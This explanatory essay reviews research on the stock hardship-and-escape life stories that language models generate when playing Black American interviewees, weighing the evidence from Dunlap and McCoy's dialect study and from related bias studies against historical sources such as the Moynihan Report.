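# Stereotyped life stories that language models generate about Black Americans

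## What are these stock life stories, and why ask a model for one?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the voice of an invented person. When researchers have asked them to speak as Black Americans recounting their lives, the answers have tended to follow one stock narrative, a ready-made plot that recurs across stories from supposedly different people. Dunlap and McCoy (2026) describe this narrative most fully in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, a dialect study in which they also read 30 generated interviews by hand.

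A typical story goes roughly like this. The speaker grew up on the wrong side of town without much money. His mother worked hard at the post office and kept a hot meal on the table, and his father was often somewhere else. There were drug dealers on the corners and sirens at night. Basketball gave him an escape. Later he joined the military, which was a big decision and the right one, and these days he mentors younger people. (This is a composite. The details come from excerpts that three different models generated, and a given interview may have only some of them.)

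The plot has five parts: a single-parent home, a poor neighbourhood, violence in the streets, a way out through sport or the armed forces, and a return to help the community. Each part is a theme, a kind of content that a reader can mark as present or absent. Dunlap and McCoy class the hardship and the escape as stereotypes. They group giving back with the more appreciative passages, such as those about pride in Black history, but it is still part of the plot because it is prominent in many of the interviews.

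Everything in the composite is possible, and many people have lived some of it. A narrative is stock when it recurs across speakers who are supposed to be strangers, so nobody can detect one by reading a single story, however clichéd.

### Persona prompts and their uses

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a person of a given description, as in "You are a Black woman." Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed the prompts in 47 earlier papers and found that they differ mainly in how they give the model its role and how they convey identity. A prompt can give the role by direct assignment, by a third-person instruction ("Think of a Black woman"), or by a scripted interview that the model continues after the interviewee has stated her race. It can convey identity with a plain description, a form-like entry ("a person of race Hispanic") or only a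 name, such as "Ms. Garcia". These choices affect how stereotyped the output is.

Dunlap and McCoy's prompt assigned the role directly, giving the speaker's race, gender and city and asking for a life story of 4,000 to 5,000 words. It didn't mention parents, money, crime or sport, so anything about those subjects in the interviews came from the model. Most persona prompts leave the model much less to fill in. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), for instance, used twelve personas that combined two ages, two genders and three ethnic groups. Models classified pieces of text as each persona might, so that their labels could be compared with those of real annotators, and this task didn't require them to invent a life story.

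A screenwriter may ask a model for a monologue, and a games company may ask for a character who can chat about her past. Dunlap and McCoy give the growing use of models to write scripts as one reason to check how well models imitate natural speech.

A more contested use is the simulated research participant. In 2023 a startup called Synthetic Users advertised user research "without the users", and proposals to replace human subjects in surveys, experiments and interviews have multiplied since. Proponents hope for faster and cheaper studies, more diverse samples, and less risk of harm to participants. The gain in diversity is doubtful if the model gives all its simulated Black participants the same childhood. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had 19 qualitative researchers rerun interviews from their own past projects with a model playing the participant. The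 template told the model to imagine being a particular participant, share lived experiences and anecdotes, and avoid generic answers. At first the researchers were surprised by how much the narratives resembled what real participants had told them, but after several more questions they found that the answers gave little context. Their experience suggests that someone who reads one or two transcripts quickly could easily miss a stock plot.

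### African American English and two kinds of interview

Dunlap and McCoy were studying African American English (AAE), and the life stories they read were a by-product. AAE is the variety of English that many but not all Black Americans speak. Dunlap and McCoy call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and other studies call it African American Language (AAL). It has its own grammar. "He be doing too much" describes a habit, "I done lost my wallet" reports a completed event, and "Your mama a weight-lifter" leaves out the verb that standard English requires. Many Americans have long looked down on these forms as mistakes, but they are as systematic as those of standard English. Speaking AAE also doesn't reveal a person's background, since a surgeon from a two-parent suburban home may speak it and someone who grew up poor in the city may not.

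Linguists who study a dialect often record sociolinguistic interviews, which are long conversations meant to capture natural speech. Life stories come up in these interviews, but they are not the main purpose. Dunlap and McCoy used 272 transcripts of speakers born between 1890 and 2005 from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of such interviews. To get generated text they could compare with the transcripts, they asked models to play the interviewee.

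An oral history, by contrast, aims to preserve a person's own account of their life and times, so the interviewer will usually ask about family, work and the events the person lived through. This difference affects how to interpret an omission. If a speaker in a sociolinguistic interview never mentions a father, the interviewer may simply have kept the conversation on school and neighbourhood games. The same omission in a long oral history would be more meaningful. Dunlap and McCoy's prompt mixes the two formats, describing the occasion as a sociolinguistic interview but instructing the model to talk without a break, as though telling a life story, so neither kind of recording is a perfect match for the result.

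### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that models stereotype Black lives may mean that a theme appears in some of the stories, that it appears more often than in real people's accounts, or that it appears because the prompt described the speaker as Black. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support another.

One quotation about an absent father is enough to prove that a model can produce that theme. To show that the theme is common, researchers have to draw stories at random and count how many contain it, preferably with a codebook (written definitions of when a theme is present) and a second reader who marks the same stories independently.

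To test whether models mention absent fathers more often than Black Americans do when telling their own life stories, researchers need to compare the models' stories with human accounts that answer a similar request. Readers have to apply the same codebook to both sets. Population statistics are of limited help because they give only the base rate, which is how common an experience is in the real population. People leave most of their experiences out of any story they tell, so a man whose father left may talk about his church choir instead.

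The stock story may not depend on the speaker's race. A model asked for several thousand words of anyone's life story may write about early hardship and a triumphant escape, because so many memoirs are built that way. Running the same prompt with the speaker's race changed or removed, and the city, gender and length kept the same, would test this. Lutz and colleagues make a similar comparison when they count marked words, which occur significantly more often in texts about one group than in texts about a reference group. Their reference groups are white people and men, whom American writing tends to treat as the default and leave unlabelled.

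Whether a model overuses a theme is a separate question from whether the racial label changes how often the theme appears. Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers find an absent father in 60 of 100 generated stories with Black speakers and in 30 of 100 comparable recorded interviews with Black Americans. The model has overused the theme. But if an absent father also appears in 60 of 100 generated stories with white speakers, the label made no difference, and the model overuses the theme in general. Now suppose the counts are 30 for generated Black speakers, 10 for generated white speakers and 30 for the interviews. The label made a large difference, but the rate for Black speakers matches the interviews.

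### The plot before language models

Americans had been telling versions of this story for decades before anyone could ask a language model for it. One of the most influential appears in a report on Black poverty that Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then Assistant Secretary of Labor, wrote for the Johnson administration. In *Chapter II. The Negro American Family*, Moynihan (1965) located the "fundamental source of the weakness" of the Black community in the family, and reported that women headed almost a quarter of Black families and that nearly a quarter of Black births were outside marriage.

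Most of the stock life story appears two chapters later, in *Chapter IV. The Tangle of Pathology*. Moynihan (1965) wrote there that Black children without fathers "flounder — and fail", and that poverty, failure and isolation together lead to delinquency and crime. He described military service as "a dramatic and desperately needed change", a masculine world with orderly discipline and rewards for performance. But by his own figures, 56 percent of Black test-takers failed the Armed Forces mental test, so most could not take this route.

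Moynihan estimated that as much as half of the Black community was middle class, and he wrote that "There is no one Negro community." But he argued that his propositions still had "a more or less general application", because segregated housing kept middle-class Black children in or next to the slums, in constant danger of being drawn in. He thus extended an account of some families to Black Americans in general, and a model does the same when it gives one speaker after another the same upbringing.

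The report joined a wider argument about the "culture of poverty", the anthropologist Oscar Lewis's idea that poor people adapt to their position with habits and values that they pass on to their children. Critics thought this idea excused employers and governments, and the psychologist William Ryan coined the phrase "blaming the victim" in attacking Moynihan. In *Daniel Geary on the fraught heritage of The Moynihan Report*, the historian Geary says the report had no single obvious meaning. Liberals could find in it a case for jobs programmes, while conservatives such as William F. Buckley used it to argue for self-help. Geary thinks Moynihan undercut his own call for national action by describing a "tangle of pathology" that nearly perpetuates itself, because government could not fix such a problem.

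Defenders of the Moynihan Report say that the hardship it described was real and that the quarrel over its wording has done harm. The sociologists Nicholas Wolfinger and Matthew McKeever, in the Institute for Family Studies' *60 Years Later, the Moynihan Report Still Divides Us* (2025), argue that the report traced family breakdown to discrimination and unemployment and called for heavy federal investment. They say social scientists learned from the fight over its language to avoid the subject of family structure, which hurt poor families. The concern applies to generated stories too, because a model that never produced a poor Black speaker with an absent father would also misrepresent people.

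The essayist Albert Murray criticized the report without denying the hardship. According to Brinkley in *Back The Centurions*, Murray accepted that it showed dysfunction in Harlem but objected that it showed little else, leaving out Duke Ellington's elegance and the colour of Romare Bearden's paintings. Murray meant his 1970 book to counter what he called "the fakelore of black pathology", as quoted in Tablet's *The Omni-Americans*.

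Sport became part of the stock story in a different way. In TIME's *Interview with Harry Edwards*, the sports sociologist remembers his father holding up Jesse Owens, Joe Louis and Jackie Robinson as proof that athletics offered "a way up and out". Edwards came to see the belief that sport could raise a whole people as a "hoax". Yet the magazine introduces him by describing his childhood in poverty, his father's time in prison, his college basketball and his doctorate. This nearly matches the stock story, but the parent who left was his mother, and his father bought him boxing gloves.

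Even among professional basketball players, the poor boy from a broken home seems to be in the minority. In the Star Tribune's *'Rags-to-riches' isn't common*, Seth Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that about twice as many Black National Basketball Association (NBA) players born between 1960 and 1990 had married parents as had unmarried parents, whereas nearly half of all Black babies born in those years had unmarried parents. He relied partly on first names as indirect evidence. Poorer Black parents more often chose unique names, and Black NBA players from California were about half as likely as other Black men to have one.

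The best-known film version is *Hoop Dreams* (1994), a documentary about two Black teenagers from Chicago who hope to play professional basketball. Its director, Steve James, told Marketplace in *What basketball can teach us about economic mobility* (2021) that the basketball dream had become a metaphor for how elusive the American dream was for families like theirs. The critic bell hooks found the film moving and urged people to see it. But in *Dreams of conquest* (1995), she objected that it showed Black fathers failing their sons without examining why, and that it made basketball seem the boys' one consuming desire.

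Writers have met the same expectations from the people who commission their work. Percival Everett's 2001 novel *Erasure* is about a Black novelist who writes an absurdly stereotyped "urban" book as a joke, only for it to become a success. Cord Jefferson adapted the novel as the film *American Fiction*. In TheWrap's *How ‘American Fiction’ Grew Out of Cord Jefferson’s Own Experiences*, he recalls that people in film and television kept offering him stories about slaves, gang members and drug dealers, and that some of their notes amounted to asking him to make a character "blacker". Jefferson thinks films about such lives should exist, but he objects when they exist "to the exclusion of every other story".

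## What did models say when they played Black interviewees?

Dunlap and McCoy had three small models from 2024 write 1,000 interviews each: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-27B. Far stronger models have since replaced them. In each interview, the model played an African American man or woman from one of the places where linguists had recorded CORAAL's speakers. Dunlap and McCoy used software to compare the grammar and emotional tone of these interviews with those of the real transcripts. To find out what the stories were about, they read 30 of the 3,000 interviews, ten from each model.

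Where the speaker came from could have changed the story a lot. The Online Resources for African American Language Project, which publishes CORAAL, lists recordings from Washington, Detroit, Atlanta, Rochester, New York's Lower East Side, Valdosta in southern Georgia, and Princeville in North Carolina. Princeville is the oldest town incorporated by African Americans in the United States, and its population was 97 percent Black in 2000. A realistic story about someone from Princeville would probably describe a different childhood from a story about someone from Manhattan. But seven places and two genders make 14 kinds of speaker, so ten interviews per model can't cover them all.

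The prompt also left the speaker's year of birth open. If a model always uses the same few decades, it will lose much of CORAAL's variety, whatever it writes about family or money.

The study focused mainly on grammar. In the interviews, all three models used habitual "be" and negative concord (as in "I didn't see nobody") less often than real speakers do, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemma left out forms of "to be" more often. The models also used these features in different contexts. CORAAL's speakers often dropped the verb after "he", "she" or "they", as in "she a nurse", but none of the models ever did.

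Somewhat newer models have a similar problem. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini short extracts from CORAAL conversations and had them write the next turn. A classifier found at least one of five AAE features in 14 percent of the real next turns but only 5 to 7.5 percent of the generated ones.

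### What the 30 interviews contained

Dunlap and McCoy illustrate the themes with excerpts, and some of the excerpts fit their labels better than others.

The single-parent home is the least certain theme. In one excerpt the speaker's father "wasn't always around". He may have left the family, or he may have been away often because he drove a truck, worked double shifts or served overseas. The excerpt doesn't mention a separation, though the hard-working mother with the hot meal seems to be running the household alone. Two careful readers could disagree about whether this is a single-parent home.

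The evidence for poverty is more direct, because speakers describe growing up on the wrong side of town without much money. But the mother's job at the post office is steady government work, and a family with one such wage and dinner every night might be poor or might be getting by. A reader who considers the whole household may therefore hesitate to record poverty, while one who marks only the speaker's statement about money will record it.

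The excerpts suggest violence through drug dealers on the corners and sirens at night. These stock scene-setting details put crime close to the speaker without making him a victim or a culprit. They would count as violence if the definition included any sign of danger in the neighbourhood, but not if it required somebody to get hurt. Neither definition is obviously wrong, and the choice between them could change the count a good deal.

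Basketball can be an escape in two senses. It can be a way out of poverty, through a scholarship or a professional contract, though Harry Edwards called the belief in this route a hoax. It can also be a way for a boy to stop thinking about home after school. Only the first is the familiar stereotype about Black athletes. If the speaker plays for fun and then enlists, basketball isn't a way out of poverty in that story, although a quick reader might count it as one.

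The military passages are clearer because the speaker describes enlisting as a big decision and the right one. That view is close to Moynihan's hopes for what military service would do for young Black men.

The pride in Black history and the mentoring seem harmless in any one interview, but across a large set they could be as limiting as the sirens. If nearly every Black speaker ends up guiding the neighbourhood's youth, the speakers share the same virtue as well as the same childhood, and the interviews leave out people who moved away, became accountants and have no interest in mentoring.

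Dunlap and McCoy also noticed phrases that recurred across interviews. Repeated wording is in some ways better evidence of a stock narrative than a repeated theme, because two strangers may both have lost a father but are unlikely to describe the loss in the same words. That evidence is weaker here because one model wrote all 1,000 interviews from nearly the same prompt, and models repeat themselves on most subjects.

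De Timmerman and colleagues measured how much the models repeated themselves. For each of 100 conversation extracts, they had a model write the next turn 50 times, then calculated how many short word sequences each attempt shared with the other 49. A higher score on this measure, called Self-BLEU, means the attempts were more alike, and a score of 1 would mean they shared all their sequences. The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. Every attempt followed the same one-line summary of what the speaker was about to say, which accounts for part of the overlap. Because the summary also fixed the content, the scores measure similarity in wording and can't show whether the models would have chosen the same plot.

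### Hard lives in a cheerful voice

Dunlap and McCoy measured the emotional tone of the text with a program called VADER. According to VADER's *About the Scoring*, the program adds up the positive and negative values of the words in a sentence, adjusts them by a set of rules, and scales the total to between −1 and +1. The human text had a mean score of 0.135, compared with 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o-mini.

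All three models were more positive than the people. Dunlap and McCoy concluded that the models expressed stereotyped content "in an extremely positive manner", and described the result as melodrama with a lesson, full of "archetypal characters and schematic plotting". This is a reasonable summary for GPT-4o-mini, whose score is nearly double the human one, but it overstates the results for the other two. Gemma exceeds the human mean by 0.011 and Llama by 0.025, on a scale two points wide.

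VADER also scores words without accounting for the events they describe. "My father left before I was born" should score near zero because it contains no strongly emotional word, while "Those hard times made me strong and proud" should score well above it. A sad life told in plain words can therefore score as neutral, and adding a moral at the end can make the same story score as positive. Because the means cover all of the generated text, they don't show that the passages about hardship were themselves cheerful. The endings, with their mentoring and gratitude, could have raised the average on their own.

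Some of the gap between people and models may come from the tool. VADER adds up the scores of individual words, so a longer sentence has more chances to include positive words. GPT-4o-mini's sentences averaged about 92 characters, compared with about 60 in the human transcripts. People in conversation also often say "yeah, I guess" and "I don't know", and such short, neutral sentences bring the average closer to zero.

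Dialect could also distort the comparison, because a program that mistakes AAE for negativity would make the real speakers seem more negative than they were. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested VADER and five other tools on tweets, YouTube film reviews and interviews, including 142 from CORAAL. It compared sentences with and without expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech. VADER showed only a mild bias, while tools trained on labelled examples were often much more biased. The test has limits here, because it measured vocabulary, not grammar, and used VADER's negative score instead of its combined score. Still, a mild bias might explain Gemma's tiny lead over the human speakers, but it probably can't explain GPT-4o-mini's.

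Dunlap and McCoy cite earlier findings that language models lean positive in general, so the cheerfulness isn't necessarily about race. GPT-4o-mini might be just as uplifting when playing a white interviewee. But the tone changes what hardship means in the story. When every difficulty ends in a lesson, a father's absence becomes the first step towards success, and the speaker has no lasting grievance against him or anyone else. Real interviewees can leave such things unresolved. Dunlap and McCoy argue that this kind of melodrama may be as far from authentic speech as the grammatical errors are.

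### A life in 750 words

The generated stories were also very short. Dunlap and McCoy's totals give an average of about 24,000 characters for a CORAAL interview and about 3,900 for one of Llama's. At a little over five characters per word, counting spaces, Llama's averaged roughly 750 words, although the prompt specified 4,000 to 5,000. Stories of the specified length would have been about as long as the human interviews.

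The difference per person is probably larger. CORAAL's component descriptions list a total of 221 main speakers across 265 recordings, so the study's 272 interviews seem to be recordings, with some people appearing more than once. Dividing the same text among 221 people gives nearly 30,000 characters each. De Timmerman and colleagues used a selection of 48 CORAAL interviews that were about 7,400 words each, including both sides of the conversation.

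Models of that period fell short on long requests of all kinds. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models tasks with length limits from 16 to 8,192 words, including stories, summaries and answers to questions. Most did reasonably well with short limits and badly with long ones. For requests of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40 out of 100. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version of the Llama that Dunlap and McCoy used.

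The scoring rule shows roughly how far off Llama's interviews were. When a model has to hit an exact length and falls short, it scores 100 × e^(5d), where *d* is the shortfall as a negative fraction of the target. A 750-word answer to a 4,000-word request has *d* = −0.81 and scores about 2. Zhang and colleagues also asked models how many words they had written, and in the examples they present, models that fell short on long requests tended to overestimate their output. None of these tests involved race, so the short length of the interviews alone is not a sign of how models treat Black speakers.

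Newer models often write much longer stories. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), a test of consistency in long fiction, GPT-4o's stories averaged 1,241 words and GPT-5's averaged 9,050. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human fiction with model-written stories whose target lengths averaged 6,242 words. GPT-5.4 averaged 6,651 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 6,817, but Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 wrote only about half the target. GPT-5.4 was a little less accurate than its average suggests, since fewer than a tenth of its stories came within 10 percent of the requested length. Still, a researcher who repeated the interviews with a recent model could probably get a life story of the intended length.

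Longer stories would be worth generating, because 750 words leaves little room for a life. That is about 50 sentences, or around ten each if a model covers home, neighbourhood, danger, escape and giving back. Details outside the main plot, such as a cousin who moved in for a year, a dull job, a first marriage or a feud at church, will usually be left out. Each parent is reduced to a single trait. In a story this short, the speaker can say that their father wasn't always around without explaining where he was, but over 5,000 words they would eventually have to explain.

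CORAAL's speakers had an interviewer who could ask what happened next, or who that uncle was. The model had to generate its account without a break, so no questions guided what it included. A summary of a life tends to keep the turning points and drop everything else, so some of the schematic plotting that Dunlap and McCoy noticed may be common to any summary.

Brevity can't explain why the models chose these particular turning points. Fifty sentences are enough to describe a childhood on a farm, a mother who taught chemistry and a career in insurance. Brevity may lead a model to choose a simple plot, but the plot's content must have another source, such as the training data, which Dunlap and McCoy blame.

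Length also affects any comparison with real people. A person who talks for 24,000 characters has about six times as many chances to mention an absent father as a model that stops at 3,900. If readers marked only whether the theme appeared anywhere, the human interviews would be more likely to include it because they are longer. A model that matched the human rate in a sixth of the space would be giving the theme far more prominence.

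### The tweets were different

Dunlap and McCoy also had the models write tweets, which they compared with TwitterAAE, a collection of real tweets containing features of AAE. They found the topics of the generated tweets "generally unproblematic". The same three models that repeatedly gave interviewees hard childhoods could write in AAE without mentioning absent fathers or drug dealers.

The tweet prompt named the dialect and suggested everyday topics, while the interview prompt, as printed, named the speaker's race and requested a life story. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to conclude that naming the race triggers the stereotypes and naming the dialect doesn't. A tweet about lunch has no room for anybody's upbringing, and a model given a list of harmless topics will probably keep to them. To separate the causes, someone would have to request life stories in AAE without mentioning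 race, and tweets by a Black American without mentioning dialect.

In discussing the study's limits, Dunlap and McCoy write that their prompts explicitly asked for AAVE, but the printed interview prompt doesn't name the dialect. If the printed version is complete, the models based the speaker's way of talking on race, which is itself a stereotype. If the real prompt did name the dialect, the dialect may have contributed to the hard childhoods, and the contrast with the tweets becomes harder to explain.

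The models' tweets may also have been unproblematic because they were bland. In the real tweets, the ten words that most often came before habitual "be" included two slang terms for people that would be offensive in many settings. None of the models used habitual "be" with either term. Dunlap and McCoy suspect that companies train models to avoid language that looks improper, and that this also suppresses legitimate dialect. The same training could make a short message bland but leave the stereotype in a long story, where every sentence is polite and the stereotype comes from the choice of events.

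### How much weight the reading can bear

Dunlap and McCoy showed that models from three different companies produce these themes when the prompt doesn't mention them, so the shared source of the plot can't be a quirk of one company's product. But they don't give counts for the themes, so "many" of the 30 interviews could mean 15 or 28. Readers also can't tell whether one model was worse than the others, or whether the women played basketball and joined the army as often as the men.

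The missing counts matter even more for the plot as a whole, because themes can be common without often appearing together. Suppose that each of the plot's five parts appeared in half of the 30 interviews, independently of the others. Only about one interview might then contain all five. If each part appeared in 80 percent of the interviews, about ten would contain all five. Readers could fairly call the themes frequent in both cases, but the complete story would be common only in the second. The parts are probably not independent, since a story that starts with poverty is more likely to include an escape from it, and that would make complete examples more frequent than these figures suggest.

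Dunlap and McCoy report no codebook or second reader for the interviews, so how to read borderline lines, like the one about the father, depends on one person's undocumented judgement. Ten interviews per model would also give only a rough estimate of any rate, even if readers agreed perfectly.

They were more careful with the grammar. To check that their human figures were stable, they drew ten random samples of 2,000 sentences from CORAAL and measured the same features in each. Most rates barely changed, but habitual "be" was 60 percent more common in the highest sample than in the lowest. If a feature of grammar can vary that much between samples of 2,000 sentences, a theme could easily vary between sets of ten stories. The study was about dialect, and reading the stories was a side check, so it isn't surprising that the themes, the most quotable part of the paper, have the least support.

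Dunlap and McCoy take the interviews as evidence that the models retain "implicit associations between African Americans and stereotypes about their upbringings". But the study didn't have the models play white interviewees or interviewees of unstated race, so it can't show that race led the models to describe these upbringings. A model playing a white man from Rochester would probably not express pride in Black history, and it would be a little surprising if it mentioned basketball, but it might well describe the same hardship and triumph.

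Dunlap and McCoy also could have compared the themes in the models' answers with those in the CORAAL transcripts, which would have required no new text. They ran software over the transcripts for grammar and sentiment but didn't read them for themes, so it's unclear whether the models bring up hardship and escape more often than the people they were imitating.

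## Do other studies find the same pattern?

Nobody appears to have repeated Dunlap and McCoy's interviews with other models or with white speakers. But researchers have found parts of the plot in other kinds of text, including character backstories and 30-word biographies. Most of these studies compared Black people with white people, so we can learn more from them about the effect of race than from the 30 interviews. However, most of the texts are far too short to hold a life story.

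### Backstories for invented people

The closest American evidence comes from models that write about pictures. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used an image generator to make four nearly identical versions of each of 50 scenes, one each with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They showed ten of the scenes to four research models and made six open-ended requests about each picture. One request was for a detailed backstory for "a character I designed", and another told the model to pretend to be the person shown. None of the requests mentioned race.

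Words such as "troubled", "low-income" and "overcome" appeared disproportionately in the text about Black subjects. Fraser and Kiritchenko interpret this as a tendency to give Black characters a difficult childhood to overcome. For a picture of a Black man running, the model LLaVA wrote about Zavier, who "grew up in a low-income neighborhood with limited opportunities" but was determined to do better. For the white woman in the same scene, it wrote about Sophia, whose parents were both successful businesspeople and who excelled at a top private school.

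Zavier and Sophia differ in gender as well as race, and Fraser and Kiritchenko picked them as an illustration. The four models wrote 2,880 texts, but the researchers compared word frequencies and didn't count how many characters had hard childhoods. They also deliberately chose ten scenes that could be read as involving a crime, such as one with a person in a ski mask who might be a skier or a robber. That could make every backstory grimmer, but it wouldn't explain why the Black characters got the harder childhoods.

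Fraser and Kiritchenko also put multiple-choice questions to the models. When the choice was between roles such as burglar and homeowner, the answers didn't differ by race. In everyday scenes, all four models were more likely to place white people in the suburbs and Black people in the inner city, although not every difference was statistically significant. The models' open-ended text, however, contained associations with crime that hadn't appeared in their multiple-choice answers. One model described guns that weren't in the pictures when the subject was Black, though another described only the white man in the ski mask as a criminal.

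For newer commercial chatbots, the closest evidence is from South Africa. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings to continue, between September 2025 and February 2026. In one, a character gets out of bed. In the other, a character collects a school-leaving certificate and can't wait to tell the family. They used twelve names that suggest different South African communities, which made 96 stories. (Another 16 prompts, about economic development, bring the study's total to 112.)

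Characters with Black African names tended to live in a township or on the edge of a city. They had little money and a family that had made sacrifices for them, and they hoped to rise socially. Characters with Afrikaans men's names had plans rather than hopes. In ChatGPT's stories, Schalk draws up a timeline from a family celebration to joining the engineering society at university, while Mthokozisi carries a notebook listing goals that "sometimes felt impossibly big".

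McKenna and Tshuma report that in the stories about Black male characters, the father was frequently dead or gone before the story began. They connect this with the Moynihan Report and a 1955 South African government report. Only two of the names clearly belong to Black men, so the finding rests on only 16 stories, or 24 with a third name that is more often male than female. McKenna and Tshuma don't say how many of these stories lacked a father, and they describe their findings as "analytically suggestive rather than definitive".

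The South African result suggests that the stock story isn't limited to small models from 2024. More than a year later, widely used chatbots were still inventing a childhood of hardship when given only a name. The result also suggests that the absent father isn't limited to prompts about Americans.

It can't show how often the same chatbots would give a Black American that childhood. Townships are areas where apartheid governments confined people who weren't white, and most remain predominantly Black and disadvantaged, so a township may be a reasonable guess for a character with a Zulu name. "The wrong side of town" is a much less obvious guess for a Black American when the only other detail given is a city. The names also indicate language and nationality, not just race. The chatbots might have reused an American plot for these characters or drawn on a separate set of clichés about African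 poverty, and the stories look much the same either way.

The results may also depend on the account. ChatGPT, given only the name Sioux McKenna, put the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna used her own account, the character became a South African university researcher who drinks rooibos tea. McKenna and Tshuma used several devices and platforms to limit such effects. But nobody could repeat their test exactly, because they used free versions of the chatbots and don't name the underlying models.

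### Strength and resilience

Other studies examine the words models choose when they describe people. In *Marked Personas* (2023), Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 short descriptions of people from 15 groups, 90 per group from each model. Most of the prompts told the model to describe a person of a given race and gender, or to imagine being one. The words that distinguished descriptions of Black people from those of white people included "strength", "resilience", "community" and "powerful". "Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. Lutz and colleagues (2025) found the same resilience vocabulary.

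Cheng and colleagues also compared the models with people, using descriptions that Black and white Americans on a crowdwork site had written for an earlier project in response to one of the same prompts. They counted how many words in each description came from a published list of stereotypes about Black people. Both models used such words more than the people did, but only the ones that sound positive, such as "tall" and "athletic". The list also included "poor", "violent", "criminal" and "ghetto", but none of these appeared in any generated description. GPT-3.5 even used the listed words more often to describe white people than Black people, since it called white people tall and athletic too.

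This seems to contradict the hard childhoods in the interviews, but the difference probably comes from what the models were asked to write. A one-paragraph self-description can cover just hair and character, but a life story has to include a childhood. A word list can also miss a theme entirely. For example, a search for "poor" and "ghetto" would miss a sentence about growing up on the wrong side of town without much money.

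Cheng and colleagues tested ChatGPT separately and found that it wrote more about people's circumstances. The words "racism", "discrimination" and "challenges" distinguished its descriptions of Black people, while "finance", "marketing", "golf" and "middleclass" distinguished those of white people. Its Black characters also have something to overcome, but it is other people's prejudice rather than a broken home.

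The same study included 30 short stories about each group. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the "myth of resilience" also appears in these stories, but their word lists give this little support for Black characters. Most of the words that distinguished Black characters were first names, such as Tyler and Kiara, whereas "determined", "worked" and "hard" distinguished Latino characters. In one example, a Black woman called Delilah Washington puts up with prejudiced colleagues at a media company and wins a promotion that usually went to white men. The story doesn't mention her parents or any danger in her neighbourhood. In the matching example, a white man saves his money and travels the world.

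A model that mentions resilience in most stories about Black narrators may do so for everyone. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) tested three models on summaries of real people's life stories, and resilience, family and personal growth were the most common themes across all speakers. When the prompt identified the speaker as a Black man, all three models mentioned growth or self-awareness less often than without that label. One model also mentioned perseverance less often for Black women.

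### How alike the texts are

In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) measured how closely texts about the same group resemble each other. In July 2023 they had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White Americans, each roughly 30 words long. The texts came in 13 formats, including biographies, self-introductions and tragic stories. They used a program to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how closely the lists matched for every pair of texts from the same prompt.

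Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, a modest gap. The size of the gap matters more than its statistical significance, because with millions of pairs of texts even a trivial gap would be significant. If the similarity scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans about six times in ten, compared with five in ten if there were no difference.

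The difference in subject matter was much larger. Lee and colleagues used software to sort the texts by topic, and hardship was the main topic in 42 percent of those about African Americans, 26 percent of those about Asian Americans, 19 percent of those about Hispanic Americans and 4 percent of those about White Americans. No other study gives as clear a figure for hardship, but the category is vague because the words that define it include forms of "resilience", "adversity" and "barrier". A text about a man who "shattered stereotypes with his compassionate heart" might well count, even though readers can't tell from its 30 words whether he grew up poor.

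Shared themes of hardship explained only part of the similarity. When Lee and colleagues reran the prompts with an instruction not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity, the texts about African Americans were still more alike, by 0.15 standard deviations. The gap also persisted in stories about a chef who cooks a special meal for a loved one. So a company that trained its model not to write about hard childhoods might still get Black narrators who resemble one another.

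The texts about White Americans also had a stock story. In the examples that Lee and colleagues print, white men repeatedly reflect on their privilege and learn empathy. These texts were no more varied in topic than the others. Their five most common topics covered 70 percent of them, compared with 68 percent for African Americans. The label "White American" may cause the stock story, since writers seldom use it unless race is the subject. A life-story prompt with a white speaker could therefore produce a tale of privilege and redemption, which is a good reason to also run the prompt with no stated race.

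### Who gets which part, and which opinions

Models can also stereotype people through the roles they give characters in stories. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from five leading models of 2023. The prompts never mentioned race, and the researchers inferred it from the first names the models gave the characters. Some prompts asked for a single successful character. Others paired a character in a strong position with one in a weak position, such as a star student who helps a struggling student.

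Names common among minority groups were rare in stories about a single character and far more frequent for the weaker character in stories about two. In the most striking example from Shieh and colleagues, Claude 2.0 gave the Latino name Juan to the struggling student 1,380 times and to the star student once.

A 100-word story about a struggling student doesn't describe the student's upbringing, so this evidence bears only indirectly on the stock life story. In one respect it even conflicts with that story, because the Black narrators in Dunlap and McCoy's interviews often end up as mentors. The difference in prompts could explain this. A model may write an uplifting story about a Black narrator when it has to make him the hero, even though it gives the mentor's role to someone else when it is free to choose.

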